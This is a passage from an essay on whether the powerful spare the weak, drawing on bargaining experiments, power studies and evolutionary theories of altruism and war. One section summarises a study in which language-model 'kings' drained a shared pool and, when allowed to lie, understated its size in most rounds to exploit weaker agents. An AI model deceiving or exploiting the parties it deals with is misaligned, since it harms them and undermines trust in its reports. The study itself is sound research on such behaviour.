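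If Handgraaf and colleagues are right, the weight a person puts on the other's welfare, a, can change with the relationship. A weak party may then do worse with a feeble threat than with none, because the threat prompts hard bargaining but is too small to win it. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, published in PLOS ONE, provides evidence against this. Its experiment gave the advantage to the proposer, the responder or neither, and measured concern for others by how much money participants donated. Donations did not vary with participants' power. But every responder still had some power, so the experiment did not test complete powerlessness, the condition in which Handgraaf and colleagues saw offers rise.

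Past dealings can matter more than power. In *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, Van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2016) combined the shrinking payoffs with a trust game. The first player could either divide 20 chips or let a second player divide 60. In the first experiment, 84 students played the first player, and being able to reject the second player's division strongly affected whether they handed over the decision. In the second experiment, second players who had been trusted with the decision were generous whether or not the first player could punish them. They may have felt obliged to return a favour, which Hume called particular benevolence.

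Responders who keep some leverage can also increase it by acting together, and others bluff. In Gordon and Puurtinen's *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (2025), each proposer faced several responders and divided the money more equally when the responders could more easily act together. In two experiments in *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, more responders lied to get a better offer when they were in the weaker position. Proposers in a weak position did not lie more, but they offered more.

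### Giving money and leaving it alone

Dictator games measure generosity, which is not quite the same as restraint, because the recipient in an ordinary dictator game has nothing to lose.

The size of the gifts is also hard to explain by concern alone. Giving away $3 costs the dictator $3 and benefits the recipient by $3. If the two are about equally well off, a dictator who values the recipient's money half as much as his own (a = 0.5) should give nothing. So a dictator who gives a stranger $3 either values the stranger's money as highly as his own, which few people do outside the laboratory, or has some idea of how people ought to behave in such a situation.

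List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, varied what dictators could do. Each player had $5, and the dictator had another $5 that he could share. About 70% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. When a new group of dictators could also take $1 of the recipient's money, only about 35% gave anything. When dictators could take all $5, only about 10% gave anything, and the average dictator took about $2.50. Dictators could still give in every version, but those who could take $5 may have thought that taking nothing was decent enough. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, also found that people gave less when they could take, and suspected that much of the usual giving is a response to an experiment in which the only thing to do is give.

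In List's last version, both players first earned their money by doing a task, and the dictator could again take all of the recipient's $5. About two-thirds of dictators now neither gave nor took. Losing $5 harmed the recipient as much as before, so concern for the recipient's welfare can't easily explain the change. A norm against taking what others have worked for can explain it, because that norm applies more clearly to earned money than to a gift from the experimenter.

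A 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, *Bosses and kings*, also shows how much ownership matters (described in Borah 2026, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*). The experimenters divided 280 people at two American universities into groups of four. In some groups, one member, the "king", moved last and could take everything the others had left in a shared fund. Kings took an average of $18.16 when the fund began as common property, but $0.63 when it consisted of money that members had first owned and then contributed, although the possible payoffs were the same. A norm of respecting what others have owned would do little to restrain a stronger group that regards the weaker one's land as unowned.

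Privacy reduces giving too. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. About two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing. So the experimenter in an ordinary dictator game is a kind of third party, and some of what looks like benevolence is a wish to look good to the experimenter. The remaining third gave money even though nobody could know they had, which is harder to explain without concern for the recipient or a norm that people follow even when unobserved.

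### Whether holding power makes people more selfish

The inequality treats a as independent of the agent's situation. If power itself lowers a, the strong would become less benevolent just when the weak most depend on their benevolence.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave some participants the role of leader and let them decide how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could choose options that raised their own earnings while reducing the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest on a test behaved better at first, but power affected them too as the game went on. Abuse was greatest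 among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

These results fit the saying that power corrupts, but they also have a simpler explanation. A leader with more followers and more options can often gain more by abusing the followers, so G rises in the inequality and a need not change. The effect on the followers is the same under either explanation.

*Power, distress, and compassion* (2008) examined feelings by having pairs of people talk face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a higher sense of power felt less distress and less compassion when they heard the other's story. But the researchers measured this sense of power rather than assigning it, so the study cannot rule out that people who are less easily moved come to feel powerful.

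Experiments that assign power often do so by asking people to write about a time when they had it. In one such experiment from 2006, people who had written about having power were less likely to notice that others lacked information they themselves had. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment with students at 20 universities and found practically no effect. A few minutes of remembering power may be too weak a treatment, in which case we can infer little from the failed replication about people who hold power for years.

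Studies of social class, which brings some power, are no more consistent. Several small experiments in the United States found richer people less generous and more willing to cheat. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, used large surveys from several countries and mostly found the reverse, with people of higher class more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help others, though giving to charity is easier for people with money to spare.

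On balance, the experiments give good reason to expect more abuse where leaders have more scope for it, but only weak evidence that power itself makes people care less about others.

### Small sums and student players

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996), in *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games*, observed that proposers in published experiments typically had no more than $10 to divide. When they raised the sum to $100, offers hardly changed. But $100 is still a modest amount for an American student. Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in poor villages in northeast India with sums ranging from less than two hours' pay to about 1,600 hours' pay. Responders became much less likely to reject a low share as its value rose, and at the highest stakes they almost never did. Punishing a greedy stranger is much harder when it means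 giving up several months' wages rather than $1, so the responder's threat to reject is weakest when the proposer has the most to gain.

The dictator's side of the problem is harder to study, because no experimenter can offer people a province or a gold mine. A student who gives away $3 may or may not give up a fortune for someone else's benefit, and no recipient loses a home or a life if he keeps the money. Both G and H are far larger in a conquest than in any laboratory, and concern might grow with the harm or give way to the larger gain.

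Engel found that students give less than non-students, so the usual experiments on students may underestimate ordinary generosity. Offers also vary across societies, and tend to be more equal where people trade more in markets. More important for the treatment of outsiders, the recipient is usually another student at the same university. The dictator doesn't know the recipient's name but can guess that the two of them are much alike. Giving 30% of the money to a fellow student is therefore poor evidence of how people treat a foreign enemy or an animal.

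### Language models under a king

Experimenters have begun to put artificial agents in similar positions. Borah adapted the game with bosses and kings for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Four copies of one model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an ordinary agent can take up to $30. Its payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave in the pool. The remainder then doubles, up to the original $120, so the pool survives indefinitely if the agents together take no more than half. It collapses if less than $12 is left.

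Borah ran eleven models five times in each of four conditions. The table totals his results. Overuse means taking more than an equal share of the amount the pool can replace, which is $15 when the pool is full.

| Condition | Runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds | Average share of turns with overuse |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 52 of 55 | 9% |
| A boss moves last, with the same $30 limit | 36 of 55 | 70% (boss) |
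| A king moves last, with no limit | 15 of 55 | 66% (king) |
| A king with no limit also announces the size of the pool and may lie | 7 of 55 | 88% (king) |

The results varied greatly by model. When the king could not lie, the pool survived in all five runs with both GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in three with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in two with o3. It never survived with the other seven models. Some kings took everything in the first round, but in other runs the peasants (Borah's term for the three weaker agents) had also taken too much before the king moved.

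This looks like a lack of concern for the weak, but most of it was also bad for the king. Suppose each peasant takes $12, which leaves $84. A king who takes it all gets a payoff of 28 and then nothing, because the pool is gone. If he takes $24, he gets 8 + 15 = 23 and the pool refills, so he can earn 23 again in every later round. A selfish king who planned ahead would spare the pool for eleven rounds, like Olson's stationary bandit. The models could apparently work this out, though their kings often failed to act on it. Six of the models answered separate questions about whether to take everything at once or hold back for later, and each got at least 92% right.

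The final round is a better test of benevolence because the king has no later rounds to consider. For each dollar he takes, he gains a third of a dollar and loses a quarter, a net gain of one-twelfth. The three peasants together lose three-quarters of a dollar, nine times his gain, so a king needs an a of only 1/9 (about 0.11) to leave the money alone.

GPT-4o, among the most restrained models in the earlier rounds, failed this test. Its king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12. Taking the $75 added 6.25 to the king's payoff and cost the peasants a total of 56.25. Before choosing, the model wrote in round 11 about keeping the pool stable, and in round 12 that sustainability no longer mattered because the game was ending. Human readers had classed 90% of a sample of this king's explanations as concerned with the common good, but a far-sighted selfish king would also have talked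 about sustainability.

For the same reason, GPT-4o's similarity to people in the first round is less reassuring than it seems. Its king took $17.40 on average, close to the $18.16 that human kings took. But the human kings played only once. They could always have taken at least $30 without losing anything later, so their restraint must have come from concern or a norm. GPT-4o's king had eleven more rounds to play, so it may have held back to protect what it could take later.

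Rules had more effect than any difference in attitude that Borah could detect. Limiting the strong agent, called the king, to $30 a round raised the pool's average survival from 4.5 rounds to 8.2 in the six models he analysed most closely. Being able to lie gave the king a larger share of the money but did not make the pool collapse detectably sooner. Kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating it so that the peasants would take less. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, their behaviour hardly changed, so they were probably not just acting out stories about greedy kings.

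The study has several limits. Borah ran each condition only five times, with settings that tend to make a model give nearly the same answer each time. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, which could not talk, form alliances or punish anyone. Several of the models were at least a year old by the time he published, and none came from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The peasants were also programs playing for imaginary dollars, so a model that took their share in the last round may have treated the game as a puzzle about payoffs. The study did not test how it would treat people with something real to lose.

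*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents' concern for others is set directly. Two artificial agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating a cooperator therefore gains the cheater 2 and harms the other by 3, so in a single round an agent's concern for the other, a, must be at least two-thirds for it to cooperate.

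In a simulation of two equally powerful agents, both kept cooperating when each gave enough weight to the other's payoffs. When only one did, the other exploited it systematically. Getting better at predicting its partner's behaviour did not make an indifferent agent cooperate, which suggests that intelligence alone would not produce concern for the partner. The kinder agent suffered because its partner was able to cheat it, a risk that a dictator who shares his money with a powerless recipient does not face.

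## How natural selection can favour care and curb bullies

In the most private dictator games, about a third of people gave money to a stranger who could neither reward nor punish them. It is not obvious how natural selection could have produced such generosity, because anyone who gives up food or safety for someone else should, on average, leave fewer descendants. Biologists have proposed several explanations that do not involve war. They differ in who receives the help, and most do not account for helping people who can never repay it.

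### Relatives

The English biologist William Hamilton solved part of the problem in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread through the copies they carry. In the form given in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a helpful act when

rb − c > 0

Here c is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and about 0 for two strangers from the same population.

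Suppose a man could take food from his brother that would let him raise one more child but leave his brother raising three fewer. Multiplying the brother's loss by their relatedness, r = 0.5, and subtracting the man's gain gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The result is positive, so selection favours restraint. If the food belongs to a cousin, the result is 3/8 − 1, which is negative, so selection favours theft unless the cousin would lose more than eight children. If it belongs to a stranger, no loss is large enough for selection to favour restraint. The rule has the same form as aH ≥ G, with r in place of a.

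Hamilton's rule concerns behaviour, not feelings. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), the rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among robots. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) found that tits that help raise other birds' chicks are less likely to survive. But *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) points out that field studies usually estimate r, b and c for a behaviour that already exists, which does not really test the rule.

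Kin selection does predict kindness without repayment, because a helpless relative still carries shared genes. It predicts none toward people who are plainly unrelated.

### Children and those who resemble them

Parental care is the clearest example of kindness to the powerless. A mammal mother feeds and defends her newborn even though it cannot resist or reward her, and in most species it never rewards her later.

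Parents cannot inspect genes, so they respond to signs that a child is theirs and needs help. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that a large head, big eyes and round cheeks prompt adults to care for an infant. Crying and visible pain have a similar effect. But other people's children, puppies and, to some extent, adults in distress show the same signs, so they can prompt care too. Reed warblers similarly feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size.

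Selection can leave such mistakes in place if they do little harm to those who make them. Suppose a parent loses 50 units of fitness by ignoring a cry from its own child, and 1 unit by answering any cry. Selection then favours answering whenever the chance that the child is the parent's own is more than 1 in 50, so a parent who follows this rule will help many children who are not its own. This is probably the best evolutionary explanation of kindness to powerless strangers, because it works even when the stranger can't return the favour, isn't related to the helper, and nobody else is watching.

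It also suggests two limits on this kind of care. If answering sets the helper back 10 instead of 1, the chance has to be at least 1 in 5, so care should weaken as the sacrifice grows. Care also depends on what the helper can see and hear. An infant crying nearby shows all the right signs, while a foreign soldier, a fish or a village beyond the horizon shows few or none.

Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, mention the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's argument that women's wish to share parenting contributed to people's general tolerance of one another. The primatologist Richard Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, objects that other human species may also have raised their young cooperatively, so shared childcare cannot explain why ours became unusually docile.

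### Returned favours and good reputations

Helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the favour is returned, an idea the American biologist Robert Trivers set out in 1971 as reciprocal altruism. If an animal loses 1 unit of benefit by sharing food and gains 3 from being fed in a hungry week, sharing benefits it on average as long as the chance of a return is above one in three. Trivers thought that gratitude, guilt and sympathy evolved to manage such exchanges. Sympathy is strongest when need is greatest, which is also when help benefits the recipient most and earns the most gratitude.

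Sympathy of this kind can be sincere, but selection through reciprocity does not favour extending it to someone who will clearly never be able to repay. Reciprocity may also explain little outside our own species. According to *Sexual Selection of Human Cooperative Behaviour* (2012), other animals cooperate almost entirely with kin, apart from rare cases of pairs that meet repeatedly, whereas people cooperate in large groups where direct repayment is impossible.

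Reputation can fill some of this gap. Among the Ache of Paraguay, hunters who share more receive more food in hard times. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) explains that generosity can benefit the giver even if nobody returns the favour, because people who see it may choose the giver as a mate or companion. People then compete to look generous. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) reports that people in experiments give more when an observer will be able to choose a partner than when the experimenter assigns one.

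Partner choice can therefore produce kindness to someone who will never repay it. Such kindness may even be especially good for the giver's reputation, since there is no other obvious reason for it. But it helps the giver's reputation only if others find out and approve, and people at war may prefer a companion who is hard on the enemy. Such kindness also does little to make the powerless person a desirable partner. According to *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (2016), the best partners are those most able and most willing to benefit others, and a person with nothing to give lacks the ability.

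Generosity calculated to impress others belongs under S in the inequality. But someone who only pretends to care will sometimes wrongly think nobody is watching, and get caught. If getting caught is harmful enough, selection may favour people who actually care, and they will then be kind in private as well.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

None of this explains why the strongest man in a group doesn't take the food and the mates. In most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the top-ranking or "alpha" male wins his position by beating the others in fights, and he generally fathers the most young.

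Hunter-gatherers who move from camp to camp usually have no such alpha. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued from a broad survey of societies that group members deliberately prevent one from emerging. They share an ethos that disapproves of bossiness, and they jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. The band starts with ridicule and can go on to ostracism, exile and finally execution. Even the strongest man in the camp can't defeat all the others together, and he is vulnerable when he sleeps.

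Neither side needs to be kind for this to work. A summary of Boehm's view from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville gives the guiding rule as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." In the inequality, the coalition raises R, the cost of resistance, until taking is no longer worthwhile. Opposing domination may later become a norm. Del Savio and Mameli suggest that foragers first oppose domineering men because it benefits them, and later come to think domination is wrong in itself.

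One objection is that foragers were not all equal. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) cites archaeological signs of inequality on the Pacific Northwest coast, including slavery. Modern foragers may also be a poor guide to people who lived 100,000 years ago, many of them on richer land. Men who treated each other as equals did not always treat others the same way. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* (2014) attributes this equality to mutual deterrence among men, and describes it alongside warfare, ritual torture and, in some societies, the severe subordination of women.

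The arrangement also depends on small groups. Bands typically have 20 to 30 members, who can watch one another and agree on what to do. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) notes that chiefs and kings commonly reappear once bands merge into societies of hundreds or thousands. If the weak become less able to control the strong as societies grow, restraint does not simply increase with maturity.

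### Killing the bully

Wrangham (2021) argues in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that such coalitions changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. If bands killed their most violent men for thousands of generations, men with hot tempers would have left fewer children, and reactive aggression would have declined.

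Wrangham's evidence comes partly from tame animals. In an experiment that began in the late 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes only for low aggression toward their keepers. The foxes reportedly developed many of the features common in domestic mammals, such as shorter muzzles and smaller teeth. The earliest known fossils of our species, about 315,000 years old, likewise have shorter faces, smaller teeth and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans. Wrangham concludes that humans domesticated themselves.

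Chimpanzees also gang up on members of their own group, yet their alphas remain violent. Wrangham re-examined 13 such attacks on adult males and counted alphas among the attackers in six and as the victims in only three. Most attacks grew out of a quarrel over rank, with no sign of planning. Human foragers, by contrast, agree on a victim beforehand and often send one of his own relatives to ambush him, so the killers run little risk. Wrangham thinks such planned killings became possible only once people had enough language to conspire.

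He admits that nobody can measure how often people executed one another in the distant past, and that theorists have not worked out when subordinates gain by killing an alpha, who may be useful to the group. His account also requires advanced language to have developed before domestication, in our species but not in Neanderthals, and he knows of no explanation for that. There is also no direct evidence of less fighting. Neanderthals and early members of our own species had head injuries at about the same rate, roughly 5%, though hunting accidents may account for some.

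Other critics question the comparison with animals or the emphasis on killing. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that domestic animals share features mainly because human control changed how they bred. If so, small teeth and short faces are weak evidence of selection against aggression. Del Savio and Mameli doubt that executions deserve so much emphasis, since Boehm thought milder punishments also mattered. Wrangham replies that most rival theories don't explain what stopped a violent alpha from taking what he wanted. This is a good reason to think coalitions mattered, but it doesn't show that killing was their main tool.

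Even if Wrangham is right, people became calmer but not necessarily kinder. *Honor in the Wild* (2023) draws on his work to argue that the self-control that reduced reactive aggression also increased people's capacity for planned violence, the kind that conquest requires. And once a coalition of men could safely kill the strongest person in the band, they could kill anyone else in it. Wrangham lists troublemakers and people thought to bring bad luck among the possible victims.

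### Avoiding the bully

Weaker individuals may not need to plan anything if they can keep away from the strong. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, explored this with a computer model of 20 agents ranked by fighting ability. Each round, every agent visits another, and the two compete for a resource. Each either fights for it or yields, with these payoffs:

| | The other fights | The other yields |
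|---|---|---|
| Agent fights | f if it has the higher rank, 0 if the lower | 1 |
| Agent yields | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agents learn from their payoffs over a million rounds. When rank makes little difference, they settle on a convention that avoids fights, in which either visitors are willing to fight and hosts yield, or the other way round.

The parameter f measures how much power matters. Against an opponent who fights, the top-ranked agent gets f by fighting and 0.4 by yielding. Against one who yields, it gets 1 by fighting and 0.6 by yielding. When f is above 0.4, the top-ranked agent does better by fighting whatever its opponent does, so it ignores the convention and becomes a bully. A lower-ranked agent that meets others at random should always fight if f multiplied by its chance of outranking its opponent is above 0.4. At f = 0.6, this condition holds for the top seven agents.

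When the agents meet at random, the convention collapses for everyone near f = 0.7, with the top half always fighting and the bottom half always yielding. When agents can choose whom to visit, they learn to avoid hosts who beat them, and the bullies get few or no visitors. Most agents then keep the convention however large f is, and the share of agents that always fight peaks at about 20%.

In another version, rank depends on accumulated payoffs. Bullies then lose income when others avoid them, drop in rank and start yielding to visitors again. This makes them popular, so they grow rich, rise and return to bullying. Over time, all agents spend about the same amount of time at each rank.

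Avoidance helps the weak here, but it doesn't make the strong spare them. The surviving convention is that visitors fight and hosts yield. Hosts cannot turn anyone away, like the African villagers who could not escape the caravans. Every agent except the lowest-ranked can find someone weaker to attack, and the lowest-ranked is a target for all the others. Bullies that receive no visitors still go out and take from others.

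That agent still does well, because it gets 0.4 each time it yields and has many visitors. It would not do well if the visitors took its land or killed it. When Foley and colleagues calculated rank as if yielding to an attacker earned nothing or caused a loss, the weak could no longer reliably rise by hosting, and the regular cycle disappeared. The model also assumes that bullies cannot stop others from changing partners, though real tyrants often try to.

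### How far evolved concern reaches

The case that evolution has produced some real benevolence is strong, and parents' care for their infants would be enough to establish it. According to Wrangham, other animals also show sympathy and concern, while duty and guilt appear to be unique to humans, so benevolence is probably older than norms. Human infants also tend to be helpful, which suggests that not all human kindness comes from fear of punishment.

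The case for evolved concern for strangers is weaker. Such concern could come from parental feeling that extends to other people's children and from sympathy that began as a way to win partners, but nobody knows how much either contributes. Upbringing and norms could also explain much of adults' kindness to strangers.

Evolved concern is narrow by default because selection works against kindness that brings no benefit in return. Suppose one person helps only relatives and reliable partners, while another also helps every passing stranger, at some loss to themselves each time. The second person will leave fewer descendants unless the extra help improves their reputation or comes from a tendency that also keeps them from ever ignoring their own child. The limits of concern can still change, because people partly learn who counts as family or as a possible partner. Adoptive parents, for example,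 love children who share none of their recent ancestry.

These mechanisms do not by themselves produce hatred of outsiders. They should leave people indifferent to a stranger who is unrelated to them, has nothing to offer and does not look helpless, with a close to zero. Conflict between groups could push a below zero if it favoured people who are generous within their own group and hostile to outsiders.

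## Selection through warfare

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that war between tribes had made people more cooperative, because tribes with more "courageous, sympathetic and faithful members" would defeat other tribes and spread. But he also noted that the bravest men tend to die in battle and leave few children, so courage should become rarer within every tribe, including the tribes that win.

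War could still favour altruists, people who help fellow members of their tribe to their own disadvantage. Suppose two tribes each have 100 members, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Altruists leave fewer children, so in a generation their share falls from 80% to 76% in the first tribe and from 20% to 17% in the second. If both tribes survive, altruists drop from 50% to 46.5% of the whole population. But if the first tribe destroys the second and its own children settle the empty land, altruists make up 76% of the population.

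The first tribe's generosity spread because the tribe exterminated its neighbours. The gain in altruism is also temporary. Both territories now hold the same share of altruists, so another war between them would not favour altruism until the two populations differed again.

### Altruists, bigots and traders

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) built a computer simulation of this process. Earlier models assumed that groups fight, but in this one, war depends on two traits that each person inherits. A person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant of them.

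| Type | Helps own group at a cost | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people have no quarrel with outsiders and non-altruists will not risk their lives for the group.

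The simulated population has 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share. His own share is less than 0.001, so he would do better to give nothing. A parochial member can give up even more, because when two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026, while parochial members gain nothing.

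Each generation, every group meets another. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant people in one group multiplied by the share in the other, so two groups that are each 80% tolerant have a 64% chance of peace. The chance that a hostile meeting leads to war is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, so groups with equal shares never fight. If parochial altruists make up 70% of one group and 50% of the other, one hostile meeting in five ends in war.

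War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. The group with more fighters either wins or draws. If it wins, it also kills a fraction of the remaining losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters, which is half in this example. Children of the winning group then fill the empty places. Before the next round, couples form at random within each group, and a quarter of the new generation move to other groups.

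Fighting for the group raises a fighter's own chance of being on the winning side, but the risk of death far outweighs this benefit. A parochial altruist would leave more children if they were any of the other types.

Over many thousands of generations, the population is usually either peaceful or warlike. When it is peaceful, most people are tolerant non-altruists, about 4% are parochial altruists, and 24% of meetings are hostile. When it is warlike, two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. Random events occasionally tip the population from one condition to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

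Neither altruism nor parochialism lasts without the other. Altruists who are not parochial bear a loss to benefit others, and they win no wars to make up for it. People who are parochial but not altruistic lose the gains from peaceful contact with other groups and do not fight. Together, the two traits lead to wars and supply the soldiers who win them. Groups with many parochial altruists mostly defeat groups with fewer, so the benefits of victory go largely to other parochial altruists.

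Tolerant altruists, who help their own group and leave outsiders in peace, never become common. The tolerant people who do become common spare outsiders because they gain from peaceful contact. In the inequality, their V, the future trade that an attack would destroy, is high, and their a may be zero. The people who make sacrifices for others are mostly those who attack outsiders. In the model, weakness is also dangerous, because a hostile meeting is more likely to lead to war when the imbalance between the groups is larger.

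In the simulation, larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which makes war and parochial altruism rarer. Choi and Bowles also warn that nobody has found genes for altruism or parochialism. Their simulation shows that the two traits could have evolved together, and they note that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override people's parochialism.

### How much war the argument needs

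Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, worked out how costly altruism could be and still spread through war. With slightly different symbols, his condition is

c < 4wq × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here c is the number of offspring an altruist loses, as a fraction of the average, and w is the share of all deaths caused by war. q measures how strongly altruists affect a group's chance of winning. At q = 2, a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60% of their wars. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them, and n is the number of people in one generation of a group. The 1/n term appears because an altruist also benefits slightly from the victory he helps bring about.

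If nobody dies in war, the right-hand side is zero and costly altruism cannot spread this way. It also cannot spread in large groups if all groups have the same genetic make-up, because replacing the losers with winners then leaves the mix of genes unchanged.

Bowles collected evidence on hunter-gatherers from 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources, in which war caused an average of 14% of adult deaths. He also found 18 estimates of F, with a median of 0.075. With these figures, q = 2 and n = 26, altruism can spread even if it reduces an altruist's offspring by up to about 13% of the average person's. This is a large loss, since without competition between groups, a loss of only 3% would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

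For comparison, Bowles imagines a warrior in a society with average losses. If his group loses a war, everyone in it dies. If it wins, he has a 20% chance of dying, while those who didn't fight all survive. Fighting lowers his fitness by 0.028, well below the limit.

The best data come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Bowles could combine estimates of war deaths with genetic data from the same area. The genetic difference between groups there is below the median, with F = 0.04.

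| People | Share of adult deaths in war | Largest cost at which altruism spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 0.133 |
| Tiwi | 10% | 0.064 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 |

Bowles (2006) argues in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* that customs such as food sharing and monogamy can help sustain altruism alongside war, because they reduce the differences in how many children people raise. Altruists then lose less by being generous, so altruism can persist with less competition between groups.

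### Disputes over the evidence

Sites vary widely around the 14% average. War caused none of the deaths at a site in Niger and 46% at one in Nubia. Bowles lists several reasons to distrust such figures. Mobile foragers often did not bury their dead, so graves may not represent them. Archaeologists may be more eager to publish skeletons with arrowheads in them. A skeleton also rarely shows whether the killer was a foreign enemy or a neighbour. Other errors make war look rarer than it was. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that American army surgeons treated in the nineteenth century had reached bone, so most such wounds would leave nothing for an archaeologist to find.

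These figures are part of an older dispute about whether war is ancient. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki writes that one side believes war goes far back and probably shaped human evolution, while the other believes it is recent. Gat (2015), in *Proving Communal Warfare Among Hunter-Gatherers*, takes the first view and calls the belief in peaceful foragers a "quasi-Rousseauan error". On the other side, the anthropologists Fry and Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies in 2013 and classed most as homicides arising from personal disputes.

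Chimpanzees provide some support for an ancient origin. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reports that chimpanzees in most studied populations patrol their borders and kill neighbours. Patrols travel silently and stay closer together than usual. Like the groups in the simulation, chimpanzees attack when the other side is weak. When researchers played the call of a single foreign male, chimpanzees approached only if their party had at least three adult males. Other work suggests that they choose to fight when they outnumber their opponents by about 1.5 to 1.

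But the comparison with chimpanzees has limits. Observers have seen no such killings at Bossou in Guinea or Fongoli in Senegal. Bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, are not known to kill members of other groups. Lemoine and colleagues also found no evidence of self-sacrifice when non-human animals fight, so they prefer the term "parochial cooperation" to "parochial altruism". Chimpanzees who fight side by side know one another well and may each expect to gain from a larger territory.

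The figure for genetic differences between groups, F, matters as much as the figure for deaths. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, biologists doubted that altruism could evolve in this way mainly because most think human groups are too similar genetically. Bowles's estimates mostly compare peoples who speak different languages. Neighbouring groups that intermarry or capture each other's women would differ less. If F were 0.01 instead of 0.075, the largest loss of fitness at which altruism could spread in a large group would fall from about 0.09 to 0.01.

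Most scholars now consider the genetic version of the theory implausible, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025). A cultural version escapes the main objection to the genetic one, because neighbouring groups can have very different customs even when their genes are nearly the same, and newcomers can adopt the customs of the group they join.

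### Whether love of one's own group comes with hatred of others

Whatever the mechanism, the theory suggests that conflict should make people kinder to their own side and harsher to the other. Belfast is a good place to test this because Catholics and Protestants there have a long history of violence and mostly live and go to school apart. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, surveyed 940 people in 22 neighbourhoods and paid each of them £5. They then asked roughly half of the participants to donate some of the money, assigning each person at random to one cause: a local Catholic school, a local Protestant school, or the charity Save the Children.

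About 76% gave to a school of their own religion and 77% gave to the charity, but only 52% gave to a school of the other religion. The researchers also addressed hundreds of stamped letters to invented charities and dropped them on pavements. Passers-by posted 63% of the letters addressed to their own side, 65% of the neutral ones and 53% of those addressed to the other side.

People who felt most threatened by the other side had a 20% chance of giving to its school, against 64% for those who felt least threatened, but threat had no detectable effect on gifts to their own side. Since people were as generous to a neutral charity as to their own side's school, the conflict seems to have reduced their generosity toward one particular rival without increasing it toward their own group. The children the charity helps can do nothing in return for a household in Belfast, although people may have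 found it harder to refuse because the researcher was holding the collecting box.

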